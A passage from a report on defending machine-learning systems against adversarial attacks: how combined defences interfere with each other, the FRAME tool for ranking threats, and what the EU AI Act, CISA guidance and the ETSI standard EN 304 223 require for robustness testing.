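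A change of more than 2% in any measure counted as interference, and more than 5% as severe. Of 15 pairs of methods that earlier researchers had discussed, 8 conflicted. Adversarial training conflicted with all five methods it was paired with: watermarking, fingerprinting (which identifies a copied model by its behaviour), a privacy method, a method for explaining outputs, and the removal of hidden backdoors after training.

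The stage at which a defence acted made a large difference. Removing suspicious training examples before adversarial training greatly improved both defences, whereas removing backdoors afterwards conflicted with it. Adding a second robustness method after adversarial training also raised robust accuracy. Order also mattered within a stage. Watermarks survived later adversarial training better if the engineer removed suspicious examples before adding the watermark.

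Sharma and colleagues found that defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations, and suggest that those applied later may combine more easily. The results come from one data set and one network, so they are more useful as a reason to test a combination than as a guide to choosing one. Higher robust accuracy also doesn't show that a combination would withstand an attacker who targets all its defences at once.

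Order matters for sensor data too. Physical checks should see the raw readings, before any cleaning step changes them.

### Ranking the threats to one system

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates the choice of which attacks to prioritize. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the model, its data and one type of attacker. A language model adapts the wording to the system. The owner rates how easily that attacker could do things such as alter inputs digitally, and how much harm wrong outputs, leaked data or wasted computing would cause. FRAME links each known attack to the conditions it needs and the harm it does, looks up success rates in published experiments on similar systems, and ranks the attacks by a combined risk score.

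It is sensible to consider one attacker at a time, because attackers differ in what they can reach. In the office building, a visitor would score high on access to the camera and low on access to the gateway, while a dishonest technician's scores might be the reverse. Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real applications and report that its rankings agreed well with experts' judgements.

Published success rates are a weaker basis for ranking attacks. The traffic-sign attacks that often transferred between research models, for example, rarely worked on commercial cars. A ranking based on laboratory figures may therefore favour attacks that researchers study over those that criminals use. This is possible even if experts agree with the ranking, because they know the same literature.

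### What laws and official guidance require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their weaknesses, with measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. It also allows backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

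Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but the provider chooses them, and Article 15 doesn't prescribe an adversarial test. These duties probably wouldn't apply to the office building's models. The listed high-risk uses include safety components in the supply of heating, which could cover a district network but probably not a single office. The Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity, such as the intrusion detector, and face checks used only to confirm identity for access to premises.

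In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. They advise operators to keep people involved in important decisions, test AI before relying on it, and make sure equipment can continue safely if the AI fails. This is close to the approach of separate limits and human confirmation, but the guidance is voluntary and does not include a test for adversarial examples.

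The European standards body ETSI sets the clearest testing requirement in EN 304 223, its baseline for AI security, announced in January 2026. Developers must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and security-test them before release, and operators must test them again before use. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it. It doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy, so a supplier could run only FGSM and still report having tested for adversarial examples.
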